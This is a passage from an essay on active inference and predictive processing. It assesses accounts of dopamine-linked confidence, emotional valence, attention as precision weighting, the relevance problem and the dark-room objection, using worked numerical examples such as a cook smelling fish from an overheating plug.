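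The comparison also provides little evidence about gamma, since the models differed in what they assumed players value, but the brain data bear on gamma directly. Activity in the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain regions that contain most of the brain's dopamine-producing cells, rose and fell with each player's estimated gamma (corrected p-values between 0.005 and 0.008). The team then added expected winnings and the current offer to the analysis as competing explanations. Gamma's effect remained significant in the ventral tegmental area (p = 0.035 and 0.039) but not in the substantia nigra (p = 0.070). Neither alternative had a significant effect there.

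This is decent evidence that something like confidence registers in the midbrain, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. The scanner detects blood flow near dopamine cells, not dopamine. Gamma and expected value are also hard to separate, since the rule above makes one a function of the other. The theory likens brief bursts of dopamine to *changes* in gamma, but the tests for those changes found nothing that survived correction across the whole brain. Later work also supports a link between confidence and the midbrain, but doesn't settle the matter. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found the midbrain involved when people relied on their own estimates over someone else's advice, and it cites recordings from monkeys in which sustained dopamine activity signalled uncertainty. Dopamine cells also respond to novelty, salience and unexpected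 reward, each of which has its own theory.

### Feeling as a change in confidence

In the offer game, gamma jumps when the 80 pence arrives and drops when the offer vanishes. These changes could be read as something like pleasure and disappointment, and several theorists have built models around that idea.

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence, the positive or negative character of an emotion, as the rate at which free energy is falling. If free energy falls faster and faster, the agent feels hope, and if it rises faster and faster, the agent feels fear. When sensations increasingly violate the agent's expectations, valence turns negative, which makes the agent learn faster.

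One difficulty for the definition is the case of a patient who dreads an injection. The patient knows that it is coming and will hurt, so there is little left to predict wrongly. *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and also points out that people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. If free energy rises and falls at equal rates, the definition makes the two feelings equally strong.

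Casper Hesp and his co-authors moved the idea from free energy to confidence in *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021). Their agent has an extra level of inference, where it infers how good or bad its state is from the expected precision of its own model of action, which they call its subjective fitness. They put a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, let it learn where the reward was, and then reversed the arrangement. While the agent's plans kept working, its confidence grew and it inferred a positive state. After the reversal, its plans failed, its confidence fell, and it inferred a negative state. This valence signal was useful to the agent because it made the agent commit less firmly to what used to work.

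This definition is attractive because it gives surprises a positive or negative sign. Finding a banknote and losing one may be equally improbable, so surprisal alone does not distinguish them, but finding one raises an agent's confidence that things will go as it prefers, and losing one lowers it. The sign comes from the agent's preferences. An animal with the swapped preferences would become more confident, and so by this definition feel better, as it became more certain of going hungry. The simulation shows that an agent can use such a signal, but not whether any animal has one.

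The injection also remains a difficult case. A patient can be certain that having it is the right policy, and that all will go to plan, and still wince. One possible explanation is that the wince has a different source. According to *Metacognitive Feelings*, theories that derive emotion from the regulation of the body's internal state are compatible with theories that derive it from how well prediction is going. On a combined account, changing confidence would explain some of how a creature feels about its situation, and bodily regulation would explain the rest.

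### Attention as precision, salience as information

The proposal that matters most for relevance is that attending to something consists in inferring that the sensory signals from it are precise and amplifying them accordingly. Feldman and Friston (2010) proposed this in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy* and supported it with simulated neurons, which they used to model how people direct attention to a place and how two stimuli compete for a response.

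The main example is a standard laboratory task named after the psychologist Michael Posner. An arrow on a screen points to one side, and shortly afterwards a target appears, usually on that side. With practice, people learn that the arrow is a good guide. They come to expect both a target and informative signals on the side it points to, so their brains turn up the gain on prediction errors from that region. When the target appears there, the amplified error revises their beliefs quickly and they respond fast. When it appears on the other side, the error gets little weight and they respond slowly. Explaining why sudden sounds draw attention requires a separate assumption, that strong signals are usually precise, which is reasonable because strong random noise is rare in nature.

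Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, looked for the gain control in magnetic recordings of brain activity. Comparing models of the circuitry, they found it almost certain that the responses were partly due to changes in the gain of superficial pyramidal cells, which in the theory signal prediction errors. This supports the mechanism, but it is weaker support for Feldman and Friston's interpretation, because in most theories of attention, attending to a place boosts the neurons that respond to it. Their account differs in its explanation of why the gain goes up.

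In everyday speech, "attention" also covers turning to look at something. Thomas Parr and Friston later separated the two meanings, and *A World Unto Itself* describes precision as a property of data and salience as a property of a way of sampling the world. Salience is the information an agent expects from looking somewhere. In the clearing, the signpost's salience was 0.69, the amount of information about the terrain that the animal expected to gain by walking there. Attention concerns how much the animal believes the sign once it gets there.

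The two affect each other. Suppose mist makes the animal misread the sign one time in ten. The expected information gain falls from 0.69 to 0.37, G rises from 1.59 to 1.91, and the probability that the animal chooses the signpost falls from 0.23 to 0.18. *Reclaiming saliency* also keeps the two computations apart and suggests that the brain aligns them rhythmically, so that the eyes jump to a new place when precision is at the low point of its cycle. The details of that rhythm are a hypothesis.

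### Reliability is not importance

A ticking clock in a quiet room gives a very precise signal, but people usually ignore it. Feldman and Friston's account can explain this, since a perfectly regular tick produces no prediction error to amplify. It has more trouble explaining why most people would almost immediately stop reading a screen of random digits in large, clear type, since every digit is both surprising and legible. In the opposite case, a signal is faint and unreliable, but an animal should still attend to it.

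Ransom, Fazelpour and their co-authors describe someone walking through tall grass on the Ugandan savannah on a very windy day. The grass rustles. It is probably the wind, so the rustle is imprecise evidence of a lion, and a system that attended only to precise signals would ignore it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lion is nearby with probability 0.01, that a nearby lion makes the grass rustle with probability 0.9, and that in this wind the grass rustles with probability 0.6 when there is no lion. Hearing a rustle then raises the probability of a lion to only 0.015. But if meeting a lion unprepared is a thousand times worse than the bother of looking up, ignoring the rustle is on average about 15 times worse than looking up.

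Ransom and Fazelpour's *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention* describes someone who walks a dog past a yard where a Doberman once rushed the fence. The Doberman is out only one day in twenty, yet the walker looks at the fence every time. The 2020 paper adds a case in which pressing a button pays a reward one time in a hundred. Expected precision is low, so attention should drift, but it won't if the reward is $1,000. The obvious explanation is that people multiply probability by value. Ransom and colleagues think predictive coding theory can't use this explanation, because its defenders have replaced values with prior probabilities. That replacement works when the outcomes an agent values are also the ones its model treats as probable, but they say it fails when the valued outcomes and the probable ones differ.

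Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole had already made a related argument in *Attention in the predictive mind* (2017), using a case that involves no danger or reward. In a 1975 experiment, Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen superimposed films of a ball game and a hand-clapping game, and viewers could follow either one and switch between them at will. The two films are equally clear, so viewers have no reason to expect more precision from one than from the other, and an estimate of reliability therefore does not explain why they switch.

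A defender can correctly answer that attending is an act, and that the viewer expects the ball game to become more precise once the gain on it goes up. But the same is true of the clapping game, so this expectation cannot explain why the viewer picks one game over the other.

### Letting preferences decide

The most promising reply is that preferences determine which precisions are worth raising. Looking up from the grass is a policy, so an agent can score it. Suppose a grazing animal hears the rustle on the windy savannah. If there is a lion, the animal is caught if it keeps grazing and escapes if it looks up. Let P*(caught) be 0.0001. The expected log preference is then lower for grazing than for looking up by 0.015 × 9.2, or about 0.14. Looking up also reveals whether there is a lion, but the animal is already 98.5 per cent sure that there isn't, so the information is worth at most 0.08.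 Looking up therefore has an advantage in G of at most 0.22, and with gamma at 1 the animal looks up at most 55 per cent of the time.

That is a weak response to a lion. To make the animal look up nine times in ten, the modeller would have to set P*(caught) below 10⁻⁶⁰ or raise gamma above 10. A probability that low would be absurd as a forecast but is legitimate as a preference, and taking its logarithm turns it into a large but ordinary penalty.

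Models with a separate preference distribution are designed to let improbable outcomes have great value, so the objection that the theory has no room for such outcomes fails against them. The objection does hold against the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's claim that attention is "nothing but" the optimisation of precision. In the calculation above, the rustle stays imprecise throughout, and the animal raises its head because it prefers not to be caught. Precision can help afterwards, when the animal stops chewing and pricks its ears, but by then the preference has already determined that the animal will attend to the rustle.

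The forager that Grimbly and colleagues simulated survived longer when urgent needs raised the precision of their own signals. This is good evidence that an agent benefits from letting need set precision. In the simulation, though, need determines precision through a rule that the programmers wrote.

It also matters whether the agent improves the signal or only treats it as better than it is. An animal can gain precision by pricking its ears. But if it gives its temperature sensors a precision of 16 when the correct value is 1, because overheating is dangerous, it only ends up believing that its temperature is 38.6 when the evidence supports 37.4. That mistake could be worthwhile if false alarms do little harm. But the number in the formula then no longer measures reliability, so the argument that precision weighting is the rational way to combine evidence no longer applies.

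### Learning what has mattered

Another reply is that agents learn their expectations of precision, and that what they learn reflects what has mattered to them. Hohwy made a version of this reply in a response to Ransom and Fazelpour. He argued that if the walker knew for certain that the Doberman came out exactly every twentieth day, there would be no reason to watch the fence on the other nineteen. People watch because they don't know when the dog will appear, and in the theory, volatility already affects how an agent sets precision.

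Volatility is surely part of the explanation, but it can't be what sets the dog apart from everything else. If another neighbour put out a garden gnome on one day in twenty, just as erratically, the uncertainty would be the same, but nobody would slow down to check for the gnome. Hohwy also says that an agent can learn that overlooking a mad dog is worse than a false alarm. That does explain why the dog gets the attention, but it relies on the agent having learned how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

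There is laboratory evidence that people learn in this way. Ransom, Fazelpour and their co-authors review experiments in which features that once came with a reward continue to capture attention after the reward has stopped. The features no longer predict anything, so a well-calibrated estimate of how informative they are should have declined. A defender could say that the estimate is slow to update, but it still began as a record of reward.

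Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replied to the case of the two films. He argues that voluntary attention looks mysterious only if we trace it to unanalysed desires, and that it comes from changes in what the agent believes. This sounds right when an experimenter asks viewers to count the passes in the ball game, because the instruction changes their beliefs about what they are doing, and their expectations of precision follow. It is less convincing when a viewer switches films on a whim, because the only belief that has obviously changed is about which film they are going to watch. In their 2017 paper, Ransom and colleagues had anticipated a policy such as "attend to what you decide to attend to" and rejected it as circular.

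*Desire and motivation in predictive processing* takes a bolder approach, arguing that affect shifts which predictions get precision, so that agents experience their surroundings through their desires, as a field of inviting possibilities. This is a plausible description of how a kitchen looks to a hungry person, but it gives up the idea that precision is only an estimate of reliability. Sina Fazelpour had put the resulting worry to Hohwy: if something else determines what is relevant to the task and sets the gain to match, expected precision may explain nothing further. Hohwy answered that people's tasks tend to go with stimuli that are fairly precise, and that people expect their own actions to sharpen the signal, as when they move a lamp to count beans. Both points are fair, but neither explains why people want to count the beans in the first place.

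Ransom and colleagues noted in 2020 that studies of attention in this tradition had typically kept the reliability of the cue constant, so the results could not show that reliability had any effect. To test whether it did, they proposed an experiment that would independently vary how well a cue predicts an object and how much reward the object brings. Their model for the design was a 2012 experiment by Valentin Wyart, Kia Nobre and Christopher Summerfield, in which participants reported whether a faint striped patch had appeared at one of two places. Separate cues told them how likely a patch was at each place and which place they would probably have to report on, and the two kinds of information had distinguishable effects on how well people saw.

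If reward changes attention while the reliability of the cue stays fixed, that seems to count against the claim that attention is only expected precision, but a defender of the claim can reinterpret the result. A 2017 study by Henk van Steenbergen and others found that a larger reward made the brain's representations of task-relevant images more precise. Ransom, Fazelpour and their co-authors take this to mean that reward adjusts the gain independently of expected precision. A defender could take it to mean that reward raises precision, which would fit the theory. The experiment can distinguish between these interpretations only if the defender first commits to a rule for how the brain estimates precision, and that rule does not include reward.

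## Checking whether the model picks out what is relevant

Some theorists think precision weighting explains attention and also solves the relevance problem, or comes close. In *The many faces of precision*, Clark (2013) said it helps make the brain's architecture "maximally context-sensitive", and in 2018 Clark, Friston and two co-authors claimed that active inference "dissolves" the frame problem.

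An unfamiliar case tests this claim better than a familiar one, because a modeller who already knows what will matter can build it into the model without noticing. Suppose a cook making onion soup smells fish, although there is no fish on the stove. The smell comes from an overheating plug behind the fridge, since some plastics used in electrical fittings smell fishy when hot.

### A smell of fish

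One proposed solution comes from predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain predicts its input and corrects its errors. The first step deals with prior probabilities, the second with prediction error and precision, and the third with choosing actions by their consequences. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the model has three explanations for what the cook smells, with prior probabilities of 0.969 for the soup alone, 0.03 for old fish in the bin, and 0.001 for a hot plug. These priors partly account for relevance, since they let the cook get on with dinner without worrying about plugs. But the plug's prior is the same whether or not the kitchen smells of fish, so it cannot make the plug relevant tonight. Proponents of the solution accept that priors are not enough. Even this partial account requires that the model already include plugs as a source of smells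 and that the cook's nose distinguish fish from onion.

The soup alone gives off a fishy smell with probability 0.01, and the bin and the plug each do so with probability 0.8. The model therefore gave the smell a probability of only about 0.034, so its arrival produces an error. This moves the model's belief to 0.70 for the bin, 0.28 for the soup alone and 0.02 for the plug. How far the belief moves depends on precision. If the cook has a cold and the model softens its table of smell probabilities by a power of ½, the bin reaches only 0.18 and the plug 0.006. The model therefore also needs a good estimate of how far to trust the nose before it knows what the smell is.

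The cook now believes that the bin probably smells, and in the last step the model scores three actions, which are to keep stirring, look in the bin or feel the plugs. Suppose that a hot plug starts a fire if the cook leaves it alone, and that P*(fire) is 0.0001. Feeling the plugs then scores 0.21 (0.023 × 9.2) higher than the other two actions on preferences. Counting only the information gained from the check itself, looking in the bin scores 0.61 and feeling the plugs 0.11. The plugs' combined score is 0.32, so the cook is most likely to look in the bin first.

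The bin is empty, which raises the probability of the plug to 0.076. Feeling the plugs now scores higher than stirring by 0.70 on preferences and 0.27 on information, so the cook goes to the plugs.

This behaviour is sensible, and the modeller did not specify the order of the search. But for the last step, the model also had to contain feeling a plug as a possible action for a cook, the fact that hot plugs start fires, and a strong preference against fire.

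If we remove the plug from the list of explanations and add its 0.001 to the soup's probability, a cook who smells fish gives the bin a probability of 0.71. When the cook looks and finds the bin empty, the model gives a probability of 1 to there being nothing in the kitchen but soup, because that is the only explanation left. Trusting the smell more would not help, because the model has no other explanation for it.

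### Relevance as a balance of strategies

Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke (2022), in *Predictive processing and relevance realization*, connect precision with Vervaeke's earlier theory of relevance. In that theory, an organism has no general test for relevance and continually adjusts the balance between opposed strategies. The broadest opposition is between efficiency and resilience, and it includes exploring versus exploiting, specialising versus generalising, and focusing versus diversifying. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, reads Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke as equating relevance with precision weighting.

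In the kitchen, focusing would mean giving high precision to errors about the soup and low precision to all others. Diversifying would mean spreading precision more evenly, which would put the onions at some risk. On this account, agents also favour whatever rapidly reduces their errors and discount input whose errors stay large.

A rule that discounts persistent errors deals well with the screen of random digits, which was awkward for the plain precision theory. The digits never become more predictable, so the reader stops attending to them. But the fishy smell the cook notices also stays unpredictable for as long as nobody can explain it, so the rule would wrongly turn the cook's attention back to the soup, where errors are falling.

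Reynolds objects that calling relevance precision weighting begs the question, because it labels the relevant signals without explaining how the agent came to pick those signals. The trade-offs are too coarse to explain this. If the balance tips towards diversifying, the cook could attend to the smell, the washing machine finishing its cycle or a dog barking to be fed, and the trade-off doesn't determine which. Reynolds worries that precision becomes a "magic modulator" that can account for any shift of attention after it has happened.

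Andersen and his co-authors describe the two frameworks as supporting each other. Reynolds infers from this that predictive processing is not sufficient by itself. That is a problem for the view that prediction error explains all of cognition, but less so for the view that precision is one part of a fuller explanation.

### Where the precisions come from

The kitchen model required a precision, a number for how far to trust the nose. According to *Consciousness in active inference*, precision "itself has to be inferred". But an inferred precision is a belief, which the agent can hold more or less firmly. How firmly it should hold that belief is a further precision, which it would also have to infer, and so on.

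Every working model leaves something about precision fixed. *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation* (2022) assumes that the priors over its precision parameters are "themselves infinitely precise", so no evidence can change them. The agent in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020) lowers the precision of its predictions about the next state when its beliefs about what to do have just changed, but the formula it uses has four fixed constants.

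The agent in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) infers an overall scale for its precisions and multiplies it by a fixed factor for each cue. Suppose the factor is 4 for the smell of the soup and 1 for any other smell. If the scale doubles from 1 to 2, the two precisions rise from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2, and the soup still counts four times as much. The agent can come to distrust its senses in general, but it can't give a stray smell more weight than the soup on a particular night.

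It isn't a fault in itself for the explanation to stop somewhere, since any calculation has to start from something. Defenders of active inference also have a good answer to Dreyfus's regress, in which a program can't pick out relevant features until it knows the context. A hierarchical model can revise its beliefs about context, precision and cause together until they fit one another, so it doesn't need to settle the context first.

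So the regress shows that what the agent finds relevant depends on numbers the agent did not work out, not that the calculation can't finish. In an animal, evolution may have supplied these numbers, as *Predictive Coding* (2021) suggests for some precision weights. In a machine, the designer usually supplies them.

### Explanations that are not on the list

Reynolds thinks the deeper problem is that Bayes' theorem helps us choose among hypotheses we already have but doesn't produce them. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes notices a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Once someone has proposed the snake, anyone can weigh that hypothesis against the evidence. Philosophers call coming up with such a hypothesis creative abduction, and Reynolds complains that Hohwy and Friston equate abduction with Bayesian inference without showing that they are the same. Philosophers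 of science disagree about how the two relate, and some computer scientists think abduction may be computationally intractable.

Reynolds also discusses a robot that Dennett invented. Its spare battery is in a room, on a wagon that also holds a bomb. The robot has stored the fact that both are on the wagon. It pulls the wagon out to save the battery, and the bomb comes out too. Hohwy has written that a system that minimises error needs access only to its model and its sensory input, and Reynolds replies that Dennett's robot had both. Strictly, that robot was not predictive. A predictive robot would do better if its transition table specified that everything on the wagon moves with it, but then somebody has already written the relevant fact into the table.

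Choosing among things that *are* in the model is much easier. *The Causal Frame Problem* (2017) assumes that a reasoner has a network of causes and effects, and describes a procedure for finding the part relevant to a given question. The procedure works locally, retrieving one piece at a time until that part is complete. Starting from the smell, such a search could reach the bin and the plug without considering the kitchen chairs.

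The model can skip the chairs because its network has no link from chairs to smells. For each missing link, whoever drew the network judged that one thing doesn't bear on another. Practical models need such judgements because even forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations, so a model has to assume that most variables don't directly depend on most others. A system that seals off parts of its knowledge may miss what matters, but one that considers how everything bears on everything else may never stop thinking. Reynolds traces this dilemma to Fodor.

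Reynolds argues that if minds are prediction machines, artificial systems built on prediction should have matched human flexibility, which they had not convincingly done in 2024. This argument is weaker now. Language models learn largely by predicting text, and they routinely handle open-ended questions, such as what might smell of fish in a kitchen with no fish in it. So a system trained on prediction can suggest explanations that no one listed for it. This gives some support to the general idea that prediction can teach a system what is relevant, but little to precision weighting or expected free energy, because these systems do not choose what to say by scoring policies against a table of preferences.

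*What active inference still can't do* (Parvizi-Wayne, 2025) examines the active inference accounts, including a recent one that claims to solve the relevance problem. It finds the new account and its predecessors "explanatorily inadequate". It reaches the same verdict on every other framework in cognitive science, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival. The paper argues against the claim that active inference is a complete theory of cognition, which a solution to the relevance problem would have strongly supported.

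### The argument that nobody can formalise relevance

Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and three co-authors take the objection much further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the objects, features and possible moves. Organisms live in a large world, and Jaeger and his co-authors give several reasons why no one can fully convert it into a small one.

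The features that might matter in a situation form no definite set, so nobody can list them beforehand. There may be infinitely many, because a scene can be divided up in endless ways. Relevant things also share no property that would identify them. A hot plug, a vole and a bare patch of shelf have nothing in common except that each mattered to someone. Finally, treating the choice of features as an optimisation problem requires a space of candidate features to search, and choosing that space is another optimisation problem.

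They conclude that picking out what is relevant is "not completely formalizable", and that organisms, since they can do it, must be doing something that is not an algorithm. Against predictive processing, they argue that an agent can assign precision weights only if it already has goals, and that the theory doesn't explain where those goals come from. They see this as giving the 2022 account a biological foundation rather than refuting it. Vervaeke is an author of both.

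The premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion. It would follow only if organisms picked out everything relevant, and they don't. Many cooks would blame the bin, take it out and go back to the soup while the plug got hotter. A creature that often misses what matters doesn't need a complete theory of relevance, and neither would a program that did as well. Jaeger and his co-authors compare their result with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system contains truths it cannot prove, but computers have still proved many theorems.

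They allow that an algorithm can mimic part of the process. *Realize What Matters* (2026) attempts something like this by translating Vervaeke's theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. But if every success counts as mimicry, the argument doesn't predict that a machine will fail at anything. Its first premise still accurately describes models like the cook's, in which the modeller begins by listing the states, outcomes and actions.

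### Learning, new variables and the body

One suggestion for getting a model past its designer's list is to let it learn its own precisions. *Predictive Coding* shows that the precision at each level settles at the inverse of the variance of the errors there. If the nose's errors have had a variance of 0.25, its precision is 4. In a kitchen full of strong and changeable smells, the variance might be 4 and the precision 0.25, so the model would give the nose's errors one-sixteenth of the weight. This is reasonable, but it also makes the cook in the smellier kitchen less likely to find the plug. The model has learned how erratic the signal is, which, as *Memory formation as selection* points out, differs from how significant the signal is to the system.

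Another suggestion is to let the model add variables. Statisticians compare two models by how probable each makes the data. Suppose the bin is always empty, and we compare the cook's model, which leaves out the plug, with one that adds an unnamed cause. This cause is present with probability 0.001 and stays until someone removes it. On any evening, the probability of a fishy smell is 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.01 if it is absent.

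| Evenings in a row with the smell | How many times more probable the smells are with the extra cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 513 |

By the third evening the evidence for a new variable is overwhelming, so models can add to the list of variables they start with. But on the first evening, when the cook needs the new variable, there is almost no evidence for it. Even once added, it represents only "something that smells of fish for several evenings". The model has no basis for connecting it with plugs or fire without more observations, and the next observation may be the fire. Most people who know that a fishy smell can come from a plug probably know because somebody told them.

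In pruning, by contrast, the designer starts with too many variables and the model deletes those that explain nothing. The designer would have to include the plug in the original set, and after years of uneventful cooking the model would be likely to delete it.

The remaining reply is that the body has already narrowed the options. Dreyfus asked what limits the generalisations a learner tries if everything resembles everything else in countless ways, and answered, "Here is where the body comes in." An animal doesn't have to reason that a predator across a river is less of a threat than one on its own side. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes values as "relevance filters" that make perception pick out whatever bears most on fitness. Some proponents of active inference go further and treat the whole organism as the model, so that its build and habits already embody what it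 expects.

This explains a good deal, including why the cook never considers the number of tiles on the wall and perhaps why a smell of burning is hard to ignore. But for nearly all of human evolution a smell of fish has meant fish, so the cook's inherited expectations would lead them to suspect the bin. Reynolds adds that a body can stay alive and within healthy limits in a great many ways, so its requirements leave most particular choices open.

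The reply also leaves precision weighting with less to explain. If the body narrows the possibilities, much of what is relevant is settled before the agent calculates any precisions, and the weighting only divides attention among what is left. Reynolds says that Kiverstein and his co-authors accept that most active inference models have specified the search space in advance. To remedy this, they add the enactive idea that relevance comes from a living body's needs.

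### What the model found and what its designer put in

A particular model may still find some relevant facts for itself. One can check by going through the facts that matter to its success and asking whether the model found each one or the designer supplied it.

The forager that Grimbly and colleagues simulated does pick out something relevant, because it has to work out its most urgent need from unreliable reports. But its designers fixed the three needs, the rule that ties precision to them, and the total precision. They also let preferences adjust only to hunger and thirst, while precision could also go to oxygen, which may be part of why adjusting precision helped more.

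Preferences can carry a lot of the information about what is relevant. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a goal. If the modeller marks some squares along the way as better than others, these preferences act as directions, and the agent can find its way by planning four steps ahead. If the modeller marks only the goal, the agent is "blind" until it plans the whole eight-step route. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 four-step plans and 65,536 eight-step plans.

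*Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) presents a model that infers its intentions by predictive coding instead of taking a goal as a direct input, and offers this as a potential solution to the frame problem. However, the paper acknowledges that the programmer still assigned the goal for each task in the simulations.

| Model | What it found | What its designer put in |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | The order in which to search | The plug, its smell, the danger of fire, the option of feeling it |
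| Forager in Grimbly and colleagues | Which need is most pressing now | The three needs, the precision total, the rule for sharing it |
| Grid agent in *On efficient computation in active inference* | A route to the goal | Which squares along the way are better |
| Agent in *Habits and goals in synergy* | The intention that serves a goal | The goal |

Some entries can change columns. For example, preferences over the squares of a grid belong in the middle column if the agent learns them, unless the designer chose training examples from which it could learn only one set of preferences.

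When it is hard to tell which column a fact belongs in, the modeller can change the environment without changing the model. Suppose the forager's grid turns cold, and any agent that spends too long away from one sheltered tile dies. The forager has no signal for warmth and no variable for shelter, so however it divides its precision among food, water and oxygen, it will survive only if it happens to wander onto the sheltered tile. A model that detected a pattern in its own near misses, added a variable for it and began to seek out the tile would have found a relevant fact that its designer had left out.

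## Deciding whether a prior preference is a desire

In each of these models, the preference moves the agent to act. The forager goes to the food tile because its designers gave it a preference for food, and we would ordinarily say it wants to eat. Many active inference theorists instead call the preference a belief, because it is a probability distribution like the model's other beliefs. To judge whether they are right, we need to know how beliefs and desires differ.

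In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the man should keep his and go back to the shop for butter.

Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief, like the detective's list, should change to match the world, while a desire, like the shopper's list, calls for the world to change to match it.

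According to the Humean theory of motivation, explaining an action requires both a desire and a belief. Someone who wants to quench their thirst has no reason to reach for a glass of water unless they believe water will quench it, and someone with only the belief has no reason to reach for it either. On this theory, desires are not a kind of belief, and only desires move people to act. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, use "desire" broadly, to include judging an act admirable as well as craving something. They also cite David Lewis's point that beliefs do not determine desires: "Any values can go with any credences." For example, two people can agree on every fact about an election and hope for opposite results.

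### The dark room

The best-known argument that prediction cannot replace desire is the dark-room objection, which *The Problems with Prediction* sets out step by step. An agent that acted only to avoid surprise should find an empty, dark, silent room and stay there, because each moment would be much like the one before. But an animal that did this would starve without leaving offspring, and real animals come out to feed, mate and play, so something other than avoiding surprise must move them. Colin Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared a perfectly predictive cortex to nirvana but did not mean this as an objection.

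Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated the problem in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. Friston answered that the surprisal of a dark room depends on the occupant's model as well as on the sensory signal, and he pointed out that some animals have evolved to live in caves. Suppose that a person's model gives darkness and silence a probability of 0.01 at any waking moment, and a cave beetle's model gives them 0.99. The surprisal is 4.6 for the person and 0.01 for the beetle, so the person should leave and the beetle should stay.

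Thornton thought this made the theory too accommodating, because almost any behaviour avoids surprise under some model. In Thornton's example, four camera robots at a football match each see a pink blob. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities in different ways and so act differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another does nothing, because it expects blobs. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag, whose checks suit its model. The last works out that there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

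Friston replied that evolution, or a designer, would keep only the robot with the lowest average free energy in that setting. He accepted that this involves a tautology and compared it to the one in natural selection, where the animals that exist are the ones fit to exist.

Friston's reply answers the dark room objection as critics first put it, since the mathematics does not favour darkness as such. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the objection as a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. But the reply relies on the person's expectation of light, company and food. That leaves unexplained why someone who expects dinner and doesn't get it goes looking for it instead of concluding that there won't be any.

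### Stubborn optimism

Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that an agent can remove a prediction error by changing either the prediction or the world, and that giving up a prediction may well be easier than finding water. Hunger would not necessarily drive the agent out of a dark room either, because hunger there is predictable. They quote Klein's forecast: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

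They agree that one reply, Friston's suggestion that people predict they themselves will not stay in the room, does get the agent out of it. But they compare this reply to how the psychologist B. F. Skinner defended his attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. People talk to themselves when nobody is around to reward them, and Skinner's explanation was that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this is either false or so flexible that it would fit any behaviour. In the same way, a theorist could explain why someone dances by saying they predict they won't stay still, and why someone sits out by saying they predict they will stay still.

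Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), replied that organisms hold optimistic expectations, some of which evidence can hardly change. A body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and the resulting error drives it to look for food. Precision determines how strongly an expectation resists change. The agent acts to make a high-precision expectation true but revises a low-precision one. Direction of fit is therefore "a constant negotiation". Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds she isn't that good, and adjusts her view, so that something like a goal becomes something like a belief. Expectations can also gain precision from habit, or from parents and peers, which is how a hunger striker's convictions can temporarily outweigh hunger.

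Van de Cruys and his co-authors say the theory is testable because, once someone has specified an organism's body, its niche and the expectations that follow from what it needs to survive, everything else has to follow from minimising error in the long run. The theory can be tested this way for glucose, because a physiologist can specify the expectation before seeing what the animal does. But nobody can do that for dancing or giving to charity, so the theorist would have to infer the expectation from the behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour.

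In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone replied by imagining a room where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. The room meets every bodily expectation, but they doubt that anyone would stay. A defender of the theory can add optimistic expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes, but then has to explain what makes them optimistic. An optimistic ascetic might expect a day of solitary meditation and an optimistic party-goer a feast, and the only difference between them seems to be what each one wants. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* is friendlier to the theory but makes a similar objection to the word "optimistic", since an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to sit in one.

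Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply differently in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that minimising prediction error over the long term requires exploring. This explains much of why an agent would leave a dark room, but Sun and Firestone point out that it doesn't explain why a dying patient finally takes an exciting trip, or why anyone rereads a favourite poem.

### Why an expectation does not motivate

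Klein objects that no expectation can resist evidence in the right way. Junker and his co-authors set out the version of this objection from a later chapter by Klein. The expectation "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone go to the tap only if evidence can't dislodge it. Otherwise, a long spell of thirst without drinking would lead the person to stop expecting to drink. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated has to drop the expectation at once.

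A theorist could write exceptions into the prior preference, but there are endlessly many. The water might be unsafe, the day might be a religious fast, or the person might be on hunger strike. Evolution cannot have supplied every exception in advance. On the Humean view, a person who hears that the water is unsafe changes what they want and leaves their other beliefs alone.

Klein also points out that if an agent perceives whatever its best hypothesis describes, then acting on an optimistic expectation would mean hallucinating the goal. If the sensors of the overheated animal from earlier read 39 °C with a precision of 16, and its expectation of 37 °C is made stubborn with a precision of 1,584, its estimate is 37.02 °C, so it believes that it is barely warm. The sensory prediction error of almost 2 degrees remains, and a reflex such as sweating could act on it. But if the animal has to decide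 whether it can safely sprint again, it will rely on an estimate that is almost 2 degrees too low.

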